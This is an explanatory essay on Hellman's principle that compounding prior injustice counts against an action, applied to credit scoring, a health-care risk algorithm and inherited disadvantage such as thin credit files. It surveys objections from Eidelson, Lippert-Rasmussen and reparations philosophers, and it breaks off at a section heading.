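# Should AI Systems Weigh Whether Their Actions Compound Historical Injustice?

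## How past wrongs reach present decisions through data

The anti-compounding principle in moral philosophy holds that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that counts as a reason against the action. To compound an injustice is, roughly, to worsen its harm while acting on the injustice or its effects. The law professor Deborah Hellman defended the principle in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) with statistical prediction in mind, because lenders, employers and courts increasingly make decisions about a person by computing how people with similar records turned out.

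In one of Hellman's examples, a man called Darnell wants a loan to buy a house. Fewer employers call him for interview because his name sounds Black, and those who meet him rate his credentials below those of an equally qualified white applicant, so he earns less than he otherwise would. His lender knows that judging people by income excludes a disproportionate number of Black applicants, and it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. Darnell does badly on all three, and the lender turns him down. Hellman suggests that employment discrimination may explain each result, since low pay can spoil a credit record, the stress of discrimination damages health, and men on low salaries marry less often.

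Suppose the method is accurate, people with Darnell's record really do default more often, and nobody at the lender bears him any ill will. Refusing him would still let a wrong that employers did to him limit where he can live. Hellman thinks this counts against refusing him even though the data are correct, but that other considerations may outweigh it. Philosophers call a reason that always counts but can be outweighed *pro tanto*. On another well-known view, there is little to object to in the refusal. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) wrote in *Bias in Computer Systems* that a credit program that refuses people with consistently poor payment records is not biased, because a credit company can reasonably want to avoid customers who do not pay.

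### From records to a decision

A predictive system starts from records of past cases. In many newer systems, an automated process searches those records for patterns and uses them to construct a function that predicts what will happen in future cases, as Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*. A lender's records show what it knew about each past borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid the loan. Repayment is the *target trait*, which the lender wants to predict. Credit history and the other measured features that help to predict it are *proxies*. (People also call a postcode a "proxy for race", which is a different use of the word.) For each new applicant, the function turns the person's features into a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The lender sets a threshold, and whether the score falls above or below it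 determines the decision or at least guides the loan officer who makes it.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual test of whether such a score is accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about one in five cases given a 20 per cent risk have the event. If Darnell's lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15 per cent, it will refuse Darnell, whose score is 20, even though a calibrated model implies that about eighty of every hundred applicants with his score would have repaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts such forecasts with a phone that recognises its owner's face, which is either right or wrong about the person holding it. A forecast can be accurate across everyone who gets a certain score while a particular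 one of them turns out the other way. An accurate score therefore does not show that Darnell himself would have defaulted.

### Two kinds of injustice in data

Hellman distinguishes two ways that past injustice can enter data. In the first, *accuracy-affecting injustice*, the injustice makes the data wrong. For example, an employer might train a system to predict which applicants will do good work, using managers' reviews of past employees. If the managers rated women and minority employees below colleagues who did the job equally well, the reviews are wrong about those employees, and the system learns something false about people like them.

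Better data can correct this error. If the employer finds a measure of performance that the managers' prejudice has not affected, the scores of women and minority applicants rise to where they should have been, and the employer's predictions improve. Some error will remain, because "good employee" is hard to measure and much measurement error has nothing to do with injustice. Hellman expects the remaining mistakes to fall more evenly across groups.

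In a second version of the story, the reviews are fair, but the state has unjustly given schools in poor neighbourhoods less money than schools in rich ones, and some applicants have weaker skills as a result. A sound test will measure those skills correctly. Hellman calls this *nonaccuracy-affecting injustice*, meaning injustice that changes people's real circumstances, which the data then record accurately. Darnell's low salary is an example. The data contain no error to remove, so a more precise test would still show the same gap.

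Decisions can pass on past disadvantage even when they rest on largely accurate measurements. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams so that an algorithm makes the selection. A society gives its best food, housing and pay, and all its esteem, to its warriors, whom it chooses through a contest that everyone enters at sixteen. The algorithm considers only features that bear on success in battle. The children of warriors still do much better, because they grew up better fed and had parents who could train them. Even if the contest picks the strongest fighters without error, it will keep passing the parents' position on to their children.

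For this reason Hellman tells computer scientists not to rely on accuracy alone to make algorithms fairer. Treating like cases alike doesn't help either, because by the time applicants reach the employer, they really do differ in the trait the employer cares about. She also expects the first kind of injustice to wane as data collection improves, which would leave the second as the larger part of the problem. Her argument against relying on accuracy alone doesn't depend on that guess.

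### The wrong target

Accurate data can also mislead when the people who build a system choose the wrong thing to predict. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on information that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

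The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the next year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

The score predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The score was a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. The score could predict cost well and illness poorly because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several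 possible reasons for the lower spending, including the difficulty poor patients have in getting to a clinic or finding time for it, discrimination by doctors, and a mistrust of medicine that some studies trace to the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This rise is the effect of closing the whole gap in illness at the cut-off. The textbook chapter *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes it to switching the target from cost to illness, which had a smaller effect. When the researchers trained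 new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent with total cost as the target and 26.7 per cent with active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem on its own records of 3.7 million patients. In those records, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a target that combined health with cost reduced that excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent.

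A recent reanalysis by Modenesi and colleagues supports this finding. They used synthetic data released by the original team, which imitate the real records but contain no real patients. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a person would have. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but it understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. The gap was 0.13 in a model they trained directly on illness. Because the data are synthetic, these numbers describe the released file and cannot be applied to the original patients.

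Cost was a convenient target to predict because it is well measured and appears in every insurance claim, and most of the industry used it at the time. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education and found that this sort of choice was ordinary practice. Textbooks on measurement advise starting from the concept and then collecting data to fit it, but the interviewees mostly had to work with existing data. If a target proved too hard to predict or too expensive to use, they swapped it for another. Whether the target captured what they cared about was one of five criteria.

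The health algorithm does not fit neatly under either of Hellman's headings. The cost records were accurate about spending and became inaccurate only when the hospital used them to measure need. Past treatment of Black patients helped determine the direction of that error. Choosing a better target for the algorithm to predict would therefore help in much the same way that fairer reviews help the employer. This remedy is not available to Darnell's lender, because the lender already predicts exactly what it wants to know, which is who will repay.

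### Discrimination, and three kinds of duty

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the health algorithm broke no regulator's rules. Discrimination law has two main concepts. *Direct discrimination* means treating people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a lender marks women down for being women. *Indirect discrimination* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, ranking loan applicants by income disadvantages women in a country where they earn less, and it is indirect discrimination if the lender cannot adequately justify it. American lawyers call the two concepts "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact".

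Neither definition mentions how the disadvantage came about. The income rule has the same effect on women whether their lower pay comes from discrimination or from something else. The cause does matter under the anti-compounding principle, and Hellman thinks this history is part of what justifies discrimination law.

Past injustice might affect people's duties today in at least three ways, and Hellman's argument is about only one of them. Everyone may have a duty to help build more just institutions. Some people and institutions may owe victims compensation for the harm they have suffered. And people may face limits on how they treat a victim of injustice when they deal with that person now. In Darnell's case, the first duty might lead the lender to support stronger laws against hiring discrimination, while the second falls most obviously on the employers who turned him away. The anti-compounding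 principle is a limit of the third kind, and it applies when the lender considers his application. Hellman assumes, for the sake of argument, that the lender has already made reasonable efforts to meet its other duties, and asks whether it still has a reason to hesitate. It could have one even if it never wronged Darnell and owes him no compensation.

### What an AI system aims at

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* when it acts in keeping with the aims and values it ought to serve. They disagree about whether those values should be the developer's, the user's, those of the people the system affects, or whatever morality actually requires. A system's *value specification* sets out what it should aim at or respect, and can be as simple as a numerical objective or as rich as a written statement of principles. The health algorithm's specification was only to predict next year's costs as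 closely as possible. The people involved may not have seen this as a moral choice, but it determined which patients the hospital counted as needy.

How a system could take account of a reason such as Hellman's depends on the type of system. A narrow scoring model can't consider whether a low income came from an injustice unless its builders give it a way to do so. Anyone who wants the anti-compounding reason to affect decisions must therefore change the target, the proxies, the threshold or how people act on the score. General-purpose assistants answer questions and draft text on almost any subject, and agents also carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching records or sending messages. Developers can write principles for these systems in ordinary language, stating a reason and leaving the system to work out when it applies.

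The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from those that provide information or carry out tasks, and notes that the literature has focused most on the first kind. A general-purpose assistant can do both for the same person. A landlord might ask it to explain a point of tenancy law, then paste in a dozen rental applications, with incomes and credit histories, and ask it to rank them.

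## When an action compounds an injustice

If the landlord's assistant ranks rental applicants by income, some will probably rank lower than they would have if employers had never discriminated against them. Whether a landlord who follows the ranking compounds that discrimination depends on the definition of compounding, and Hellman's leaves several questions unanswered.

Hellman chose the word "compound" because it can mean both to make worse and to mix, and the definition has a condition for each meaning. Under the *augmentation condition*, the action must add to or entrench the harm of an earlier injustice. Under the *involvement condition*, the actor must take the injustice, or its effects, as a reason for acting, so that the new harm results from both what the wrongdoer did and what the actor does now. Someone who meets both conditions bears some responsibility for the added harm, but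 none for the original wrong.

Hellman's July 2020 draft starts from a looser version, in which the actor must engage "sufficiently" with the injustice, and uses cases to work out how much engagement is enough. The abstract of Hellman's 2024 article states the principle itself in almost the same words as the draft.

### The insurer, the employer and the shop

Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year than a similar woman who hasn't been abused. A life insurer that bases its prices on the risk of death will charge her more. Leaving her abuser won't lower the price, because abusers are especially likely to kill women who leave.

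The insurer meets both conditions. Amy has already suffered physically and emotionally, and the higher premium adds a financial cost. The insurer also uses the abuse to set her price, so it is more than a bystander. (Hellman thinks bystanders sometimes have a duty to intervene too, but that is a different duty.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the principle as a reason not to carry an injustice forward "or into other domains", which fits this case because the premium extends the harm of the abuse from Amy's home to her finances.

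Lenders and employers seldom have a record of the wrong itself, so a principle limited to cases like Amy's would rarely apply. Hellman therefore turns to Aliyah, who learned little at school because the state had distributed money unjustly between neighbourhoods. An employer rejects her because she lacks the skills for the job, and has no interest in how she came to lack them. Hellman considers excusing the employer on this ground but decides that would be "too forgiving". The state is more responsible than the employer for Aliyah's difficulties, but the employer chooses its criteria and how much weight to give each, and it can't ignore that some applicants have poor skills because of injustice. Hellman widens the involvement condition so that an actor is involved if its reason for acting is either the injustice itself or one of the injustice's immediate effects.

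In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) drew on an earlier legal version of the idea in a 1969 US appeals court decision, *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*. The court prohibited a seniority system that in effect kept Black employees out of a company's better-paid jobs. It held that an employer whose system "carries forward the incidents of discrimination into the present" was still discriminating, unless safety and efficiency required the system.

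The same chapter has a case where someone worsens the harm of a wrong without compounding it. As Eidelson retells it, an entrepreneur opens a business down the street from a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new business takes customers the competitor badly needs, which worsens the harm of the robbery. But the entrepreneur compounds the wrong only if the robbery, or the trouble it caused, is a reason for opening now. Suppose two entrepreneurs would do identical damage, but one picks the street because the robbery has weakened the shop already there, and the other because the rent is low. On Hellman's definition, only the first compounds the robbery.

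The employer's control over its criteria also can't explain its involvement in Aliyah's bad schooling, because the entrepreneur who wants low rent has just as much control over where and when to open. The difference must lie in their reasons. The employer rejects Aliyah because of her poor skills, whereas the competitor's troubles play no part in the entrepreneur's choice of a cheap street.

### Which wrongs count

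Hellman calls the injustice to Amy largely noncomparative, because an assault wrongs her regardless of how anyone treats other people. The injustice to Aliyah is largely comparative, because the state gave her school less than it gave others without an adequate justification. Many wrongs have both aspects. Women suffer most domestic violence, for example, and Aliyah's school may have fallen below what every member of the community is entitled to, whatever other schools had. An actor can compound either kind of injustice, whether it was an isolated act or part of a system. The definition doesn't require the victim to belong to a disadvantaged group.

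An action compounds an injustice only if there was a prior wrong. Hellman calls a harm that doesn't trace back to any wrong a *misfortune*, and gives the example of a prisoner called Brett. He grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. He committed a crime at eighteen and is now up for parole. Crime in a person's family predicts reoffending, but anyone who thinks the state shouldn't count it against Brett may believe that people also have a reason not to compound misfortune. Hellman doesn't reject this view or argue that misfortune is irrelevant. She limits her argument to injustice as a starting point because she is more confident about it.

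### Where injustice enters a prediction

Hellman applies the definition to statistical decisions by distinguishing two correlations that injustice can create. In the *direct case*, injustice links the proxy to the target trait. Suppose a lender's algorithm uses sex to predict creditworthiness, and sex predicts it because employers pay women less than men for comparable work. Using sex would then compound the injustice in pay. In the *indirect case*, injustice links a protected trait to the proxy. For example, the lender uses income instead of sex, and women have lower incomes because of the same injustice.

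In the direct case, sex is a useful proxy for this lender largely because employers underpay women. In the indirect case, income would help predict repayment even without discrimination, but the injustice affects who has a low income.

Hellman's names are easy to confuse with direct and indirect discrimination. The two distinctions match in the lending examples, where using sex is direct discrimination and using income may be indirect discrimination, but they don't always match. A history of abuse can be a direct case even if it isn't a protected trait like sex or race. Aliyah's case fits neither description exactly. It resembles the indirect case because her poor skills would predict poor work in any society, but the injustice she suffered was tied to her neighbourhood, and Hellman's example doesn't mention a protected trait. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*,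 a report of a talk Hellman gave in October 2020, defines the terms differently. It counts a case as direct if the decision-maker uses the injustice itself, as Amy's insurer does, and indirect if the decision-maker uses a closely related trait that the injustice caused. Aliyah's case is plainly indirect in that sense. The draft's version is more useful to someone building a predictive system because it identifies which correlation to examine.

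Both cases concern correlations across a population, while the augmentation condition concerns a particular person, so a decision can fit one of the cases without meeting the condition. Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice and who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates' qualifications. This is a direct case because racial injustice explains why the generalisation holds, but the decision doesn't worsen any earlier injustice to this candidate. A decision-maker who relies on a correlation that comes from injustice is therefore probably compounding injustice against some of the people they reject, but the correlation doesn't show which ones.

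Some disparities don't involve compounding. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court recognised a claim of indirect sex discrimination against a minimum height for prison guards. The rule excluded far more women than men because women are, for biological reasons, shorter on average. As Eidelson notes, Hellman accepts that indirect discrimination of this sort doesn't compound an injustice, so if the rule is wrong, it must be wrong for another reason.

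### What it takes for an effect to be a reason

The definition's clause about effects matters most because it covers Aliyah and nearly everyone whom an algorithm scores on ordinary data. Eidelson argues against the clause by altering two of Hellman's cases.

One is a version of the robbery case in which the new business belongs to a company that opens a branch wherever there is unmet demand for its products. The robbery has left the competitor unable to serve its customers, so the company moves in to serve them. The unmet demand is an effect of the robbery, so the company literally meets the definition, because it takes an effect of the wrong as its reason. But Eidelson thinks it does nothing wrong. It could hold back until the robbed business recovers, but that would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the money far more.

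The other is a case from Hellman's 2017 chapter, in which a state deciding whom to release early from prison uses a history of suffering child abuse to predict reoffending. Eidelson replaces this variable with a personality test that measures how prone a person is to violence. In this version, one prisoner was abused as a child, does badly on the test, and would have done better without the abuse. The state is indifferent to the abuse, since it is assessing a trait that would matter just as much in a world without child abuse, and it treats everyone with that trait alike. Eidelson grants that using the history of abuse itself might make one uneasy, but finds no similar objection to using the test.

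Hellman and Eidelson disagree about whether it matters under what description an actor takes something as a reason. The insurer considers Amy's abuse as abuse, while the state considers the prisoner's violent disposition, which happens to be an effect of abuse. Hellman's definition covers both cases. Eidelson thinks that only actors like the insurer engage with the wrong in a way that could make it partly their own, though he has his own explanation of what troubles people about the insurer. According to Eidelson, Hellman has replied that she still sees a wrong in all the cases her definition covers, and that their intuitions may differ.

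The altered robbery is the weaker of the two examples. Hellman presents the principle as a limit on how people treat victims of injustice in their interactions with them, and a company choosing a location isn't assessing the competitor or deciding what to give it. A defender could exclude the company by requiring that the actor make a decision *about* the victim, and the principle would still apply to Aliyah's employer. That requirement wouldn't exclude the personality test, because the state is making a decision about the prisoner. It seems that anyone who thinks the employer has a reason to hesitate over Aliyah's skills should accept that the state has one too, although the danger to other people may easily outweigh it.

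Whether algorithmic decisions breach the duty not to compound injustice depends heavily on this clause. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes several versions of the duty and argues that decisions made with the help of algorithms rarely breach some of them. If the duty forbids only taking an injustice itself as a reason, Amy's insurer breaches it, but a hiring tool that scores test results and past jobs does not, because nothing in its data refers to an injustice as such. Extending the duty to the *effects* of injustice, but only where the actor thinks of them as effects of injustice, would change little, since few employers think of a test result in that way. But if the duty applies whenever the fact the actor relies on actually resulted from injustice, tools that use income, schooling or health will breach it constantly.

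Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, begins with a rough definition of this broad kind. One compounds injustice when facts that result from a prior injustice "form part of one's reason" for imposing further disadvantages on its victims. Unlike Hellman's refined version, this definition doesn't require the effects to be immediate. It also refers to "further disadvantages", which describes a refused job better than "harm" does. And it requires only that the facts be *part* of the reason, so it can cover a score that combines a low income with dozens of other features. He then argues that complexities in Hellman's formulation require various amendments, and that even with these, other duties better explain people's intuitions about these cases.

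Machine learning also poses some difficulty for Hellman's argument that the employer is involved because it decides which criteria to use and how to weigh them. An employer that buys a hiring tool may do neither. The training process sets the weights, and the manager who reads the score may not know that schooling affected it. As far as the manager knows, the reason for the decision is the score. One can reply that the employer chose to let such a process decide, and that the features that lower Aliyah's score are the real grounds for her rejection whether or not anybody looks at them. That reply is plausible, but it relies on the broad reading of "reason", in which a reason is whatever the decision is based on, even if nobody had it in mind.

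### Whether the actor has to know

An employer could reject Aliyah for her poor skills without knowing anything about her school. Read literally, the involvement condition doesn't require that knowledge. The employer would still compound the injustice, because her poor skills are in fact an effect of it.

Hellman argues that an employer who doesn't know whether injustice lies behind a correlation may still have a reason not to rely on it. People have to decide on the best evidence they have, and they have this reason if the evidence suggests injustice. Its strength depends partly on how likely it is that they would be compounding an injustice. They don't need to be certain, though Hellman allows that public policy may require more certainty than an individual decision does.

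Suppose everything the employer can find out suggests that Aliyah went to one of the underfunded schools, when really she went to an excellent one and did no work. Rejecting her would compound no injustice, yet the employer has a reason to hesitate. This is slightly odd, but reasons to avoid a risk are often like this. A driver should slow down on a street where children usually play, even on a day when they are all indoors. So when someone uses the principle to make a decision, it applies to actions that will *probably* compound an injustice.

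Eidelson points out that an employer who knows exactly why Aliyah's skills are poor may still care only about the skills. In that case the injustice is no part of what justifies the employer's decision, so giving the employer more information doesn't answer his objection. Hellman, by contrast, thinks an employer can be involved in an injustice without knowing about it.

### Refusing a benefit

The insurer charges Amy more than it would charge another customer, but the employer takes nothing from Aliyah. She had no job there before she applied, so the rejection leaves her no worse off than she was. If harm meant being left worse off than before applying, the augmentation condition would exclude most of the decisions Hellman wants to discuss, because lenders and employers mostly decide whether to give people something.

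Hellman doesn't specify a baseline. One candidate is what would have happened if the actor had decided the other way. By that baseline, rejecting Aliyah makes her worse off, because she would otherwise have had the job. But then every refusal of a victim of injustice counts as additional harm, even when the refusal has nothing to do with the injustice. Suppose another applicant is so good that she would have beaten Aliyah even if Aliyah's school had been excellent. Rejecting Aliyah would still count as additional harm, although her schooling isn't the reason she was rejected.

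A better baseline is what would have happened without the injustice. If Aliyah would have got the job with good schooling, her rejection is a further effect of the bad schooling and the employer has extended its harm, but not if she would have lost to the stronger applicant anyway. Eidelson seems to read Hellman this way when he describes her concern as "pinning more effects to the same causal chains", rather than piling burdens on people who already have many. The baseline also deals with a complication in Amy's case. The insurer may leave her better off than if it had refused to deal with her, because an expensive policy may be better than none, but she still pays more than she would have if nobody had abused her.

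Nobody can observe this baseline. To say whether Aliyah would have got the job, we have to guess how much she would have learned at a good school and who else would have applied. If the state had funded every school in her neighbourhood properly, she would have had more skilled competitors and might have lost to one of them. For a single rejected applicant, the answer will often be at best a probability.

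To compound an injustice, a refusal must also deny the person something worth having. Eidelson, making a different point about mortgages, describes borrowers who get a loan under relaxed criteria, default, and end up in foreclosure or bankruptcy, worse off than if the bank had refused them. Refusing such a borrower would not add to the harm of an earlier injustice, even if the bank's only reason was the borrower's low pay, caused by discrimination.

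### How remote an effect may be

Hellman's refined definition covers only the "immediate" effects of an injustice, and elsewhere in the draft she writes of "direct effects". The 2017 chapter, as Eidelson quotes it, uses "effects" with no adjective. The adjectives exclude less than one might expect. Hellman counts the fact that Darnell, the borrower, is unmarried as a direct effect of discrimination, though discrimination affected it only through his salary. She also discusses someone whose abusive partner was once a victim of abuse. She thinks the partner's history counts against leaving but the danger outweighs it. The causal chain in this case runs through the partner's own abusive behaviour, for which one would normally hold the partner responsible.

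If chains like these count, it is hard to say which don't. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) turns this into an objection by comparing two algorithms. One is a predictive policing system that uses historical crime data to decide where to send officers. Injustice has tainted the data, and the paper accepts that one can criticise the system for compounding it. The other algorithm processes video. The paper objects that Hellman's argument also counts against this one, because unjust social conditions helped produce the racial differences in crime rates.

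Hellman could answer that the unjust conditions are too remote from what a camera records to be part of anyone's reason for acting on it. She would then need a cut-off that excludes crime but still includes Darnell's marital status, and counting the steps in each chain is unlikely to supply one. She could instead accept the conclusion. There would then be some reason against acting on the video, but the value of identifying an offender would usually outweigh it. She treats the abusive partner this way, and this answer fits the rest of her view better. But it concedes something to the objection, because differences in weight, rather than the definition, would have to explain why one algorithm seems objectionable and the other doesn't.

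Some of those differences follow from what Hellman says about evidence. A longer causal chain has more links that might be missing, so the probability that injustice caused the trait usually falls with distance, and the reason weakens accordingly. When historians or economists have documented every link, distance no longer weakens the reason in this way, and the draft gives no other ground for weakening it. Some well-documented chains begin before the job or loan applicant was born. Lippert-Rasmussen's rough definition refers to further disadvantages for "the victims of this prior injustice", and someone born afterwards is not obviously one of them.

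## Wrongs done to earlier generations

In 1955 a bank refuses a woman called Odessa a mortgage because she is Black, and she rents for the rest of her life. Her son Raymond, born in 1958, has no house to inherit or borrow against, so he rents too. His daughter Nicole is born in 1996, and he dies in 2020. Nicole has never had a relative who could guarantee a loan or share an established credit card with her. When she applies for a mortgage at thirty, she has a *thin credit file*, a record with too few accounts to show a lender much. The lender has never dealt with her family and its data are correct, but it turns her down because applicants with thin files default more often.

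The bank plainly wronged Odessa. Suppose for now that nobody has discriminated against Raymond or Nicole since. Hellman's principle protects victims of injustice, and it is unclear whether Nicole is one. Hellman defines a misfortune as a harm that isn't traceable to a wrong done to the person who suffers it, which would make Nicole's thin file a misfortune. But the next sentence of the draft counts a harm as an injustice if it results from a wrong, without requiring that the wrong was done to the person harmed. The principle therefore covers Nicole under the second definition but may not under the first.

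The wider definition covers a great many people, because almost everyone has an ancestor who was wronged. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, reserves the term "historical injustice" for a narrower class, typically serious and widespread wrongs by one community against another that have lasting unjust results. A neighbour's theft from someone's ancestor in the nineteenth century doesn't qualify unless an institutional system favoured people like the thief. Odessa's refusal qualifies if it was part of a system such as redlining, in which lenders denied mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods. Hellman lets isolated wrongs count too, so the principle itself wouldn't exclude the neighbour's theft.

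### The non-identity problem

On the narrower definition, Nicole is a victim only if somebody wronged her, and the obvious way to show this is to show that the refusal in 1955 harmed her. The *non-identity problem*, a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit developed, suggests that it didn't. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. If Odessa had got her mortgage, she would have lived on another street and spent her days differently, so any child she had would almost certainly not have been Raymond. Without Raymond there would be no Nicole. As long as Nicole's life is worth living, the refusal hasn't made her worse off, because without it she wouldn't have existed.

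The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* applies the non-identity problem to Robert, a descendant of enslaved people. If compensation means putting people where they would have been without the wrong, Robert can't be compensated, because without the wrong he would never have existed. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, reduces the argument to three assumptions: people can claim redress only for an injury; an event can't injure people who would never have existed without it; and wrongs on the scale of slavery changed who met whom so thoroughly that nobody now alive would have existed without them. Together, these imply that nobody alive can claim redress for those wrongs. Lambrecht avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first assumption.

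The problem also affects the augmentation condition if the baseline is what would have happened without the injustice. Aliyah would still have existed if the state had funded her school properly, but if the bank had lent to Odessa, Nicole would not have existed to apply for a loan.

If the bank had instead refused Odessa in 1960, when Raymond was two, he would be a victim in the ordinary sense. He would have existed either way, and growing up without the house would have made him worse off. Nicole still would not be a victim in that sense.

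One response is to measure Nicole's life against a fixed standard instead of comparing it with another life she might have had. On this *threshold* account, a past wrong harms people if it causes them to fall below the standard, for instance what a minimally good life requires. Lambrecht objects that this excludes too much. Stealing a bicycle seldom pushes its owner below such a standard, and many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America now live comfortably above it. Nicole, who has a job and a decent rented flat, may well be above it too. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* reports a proposal by the philosopher Waligore that past injustice can help determine where the standard lies. A standard that included access to ordinary credit would cover Nicole, but someone would have to justify setting it there, and the justification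 might rest mainly on what everyone is owed today rather than on what happened in 1955.

### Compensation that never came

George Sher and Bernard Boxill keep the ordinary notion of harm. *Compensation for Historic Injustices* (Cohen 2009) summarises their argument that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation, and that failing to provide it is a further wrong. This further wrong can occur after a victim's child already exists. Boxill imagines Tom and Beulah, who win their freedom from slavery but receive no reparation, and later have a daughter, Eulah. From her conception onward, every day that the government fails to pay her parents makes this particular child's upbringing poorer.

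The same reasoning applies to each generation of a family. The bank owed Odessa compensation from 1955, and it harmed Raymond by not paying her after he was conceived. For Nicole, the relevant period begins with her own conception in the mid-1990s. If the family had bought a house in 1955, it would have had different children, so the right comparison is a family that rented for forty years and then received what the bank owed it. Money at that point might have let Raymond buy a house and later guarantee a loan for his daughter. Sher claims only that a child would "probably" have been better off, so the argument shows at most that Nicole's credit file would probably have been better.

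Janna Thompson, another philosopher of reparations, doubts even this much, writing that "where human choice is involved, there is no fact of the matter" about what people would have done. Victims might have gambled the money away or given it to somebody else. Sher accepts that claims can fade, because over time more of a family's position comes from what its own members did or failed to do.

Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, replies that the wrongdoer refuses to pay again every day, whereas this argument treats the failure to pay as a single event long ago. Butt imagines a gambler who loses all his money each year on his birthday. A wrongdoer has owed him compensation for ten years. If the wrongdoer had paid at the start, the gambler would have lost the money by now. Butt argues that he is still owed it, just as he would be if he had asked for it ten seconds before placing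 a bet and again ten seconds after. The debt can grow if non-payment causes further losses, but it can't shrink.

Butt uses an example to explain how a descendant can inherit a claim. A man injures a woman and owes her £10,000 for years of pain. On her deathbed she begs him to pay so that she can leave the money to her daughter, and he refuses. Butt concludes that he now owes the daughter. We only need to work out who would have inherited the money if he had paid just before the mother died, not how she would have spent it over a lifetime. The wrongdoer's heirs can also inherit his debt, at least if they receive an estate worth more than he owed.

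On this view, Odessa's claim passed to Raymond when she died and to Nicole in 2020. Thompson would disagree, because she thinks descendants can inherit claims only to possessions taken from their ancestors, and the bank took nothing that Odessa already owned. Butt's position seems stronger, since someone who loses a house through a refused mortgage may be as badly off as someone who loses it through theft.

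However, inheritance supports the anti-compounding principle less than it supports reparations. It shows that somebody owes Nicole money, but a person who is owed money can still have excellent credit. A lender compounds an injustice only if it acts on one of the injustice's effects. Most of what made Nicole's file thin happened before 2020, while the claim still belonged to Odessa or Raymond, so the link between the injustice and her file depends on Sher and Boxill's argument. That argument works only if someone owed the family compensation during those years. If the bank had collapsed in 1970 and neither a successor nor the state had taken on its duty, nobody would have been wronging Raymond by failing to pay him when Nicole was born.

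Philosophers of reparations also object that the argument makes Nicole's grievance about an unpaid debt instead of a racist refusal. This objection matters if the aim is to explain what people today are owed for 1955, but it matters much less for Hellman's principle, which requires only that the applicant has suffered some injustice, and an unpaid debt can be one.

### Injustice that continues

The example so far assumes that nobody has discriminated against Odessa's descendants, which is unrealistic. Page (2022), in *Reparations for White Supremacy?*, defends a "structural turn" in writing about reparations to Black Americans, which replaces the view of slavery as a single episode with a long history of state-sponsored injustice. Suppose Raymond went to an underfunded school, employers passed him over, and a lender steered Nicole into an expensive loan when she was twenty. Nicole is then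 a victim in her own right, and so was her father during her childhood. The principle applies to her as it does to Darnell, and applying it doesn't require any theory about the dead.

Sceptics say that the argument then no longer depends on the past. *From Historical to Enduring Injustice* sets out their view that when the victims of a historical injustice are still oppressed, the case for change rests on the present oppression. For Hellman this is hardly an objection, because the steering could have happened last year and still count as a prior injustice. The older history would serve mainly as evidence that the steering was not an accident.

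Appealing to continuing injustice also makes it easier to deal with a problem about causation. Lambrecht points out that so much happened between slavery and the present that a Black American's disadvantage might have come about without slavery, through Jim Crow laws or redlining. If a cause must make a difference to its effect, we then can't say that slavery caused the disadvantage. Counting everything that contributed as a cause doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Lambrecht's examples, a trespasser blocks a man's driveway, so the man takes a bus, which terrorists attack. The trespasser contributed to the man's injuries but surely doesn't owe him compensation. Someone demanding redress for one particular wrong needs to solve this problem, but Nicole's lender may not have to. If the competing explanations of her thin file are all injustices done to her or her father during her lifetime,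 the lender needn't decide among them.

### Groups, and wrongs without harm

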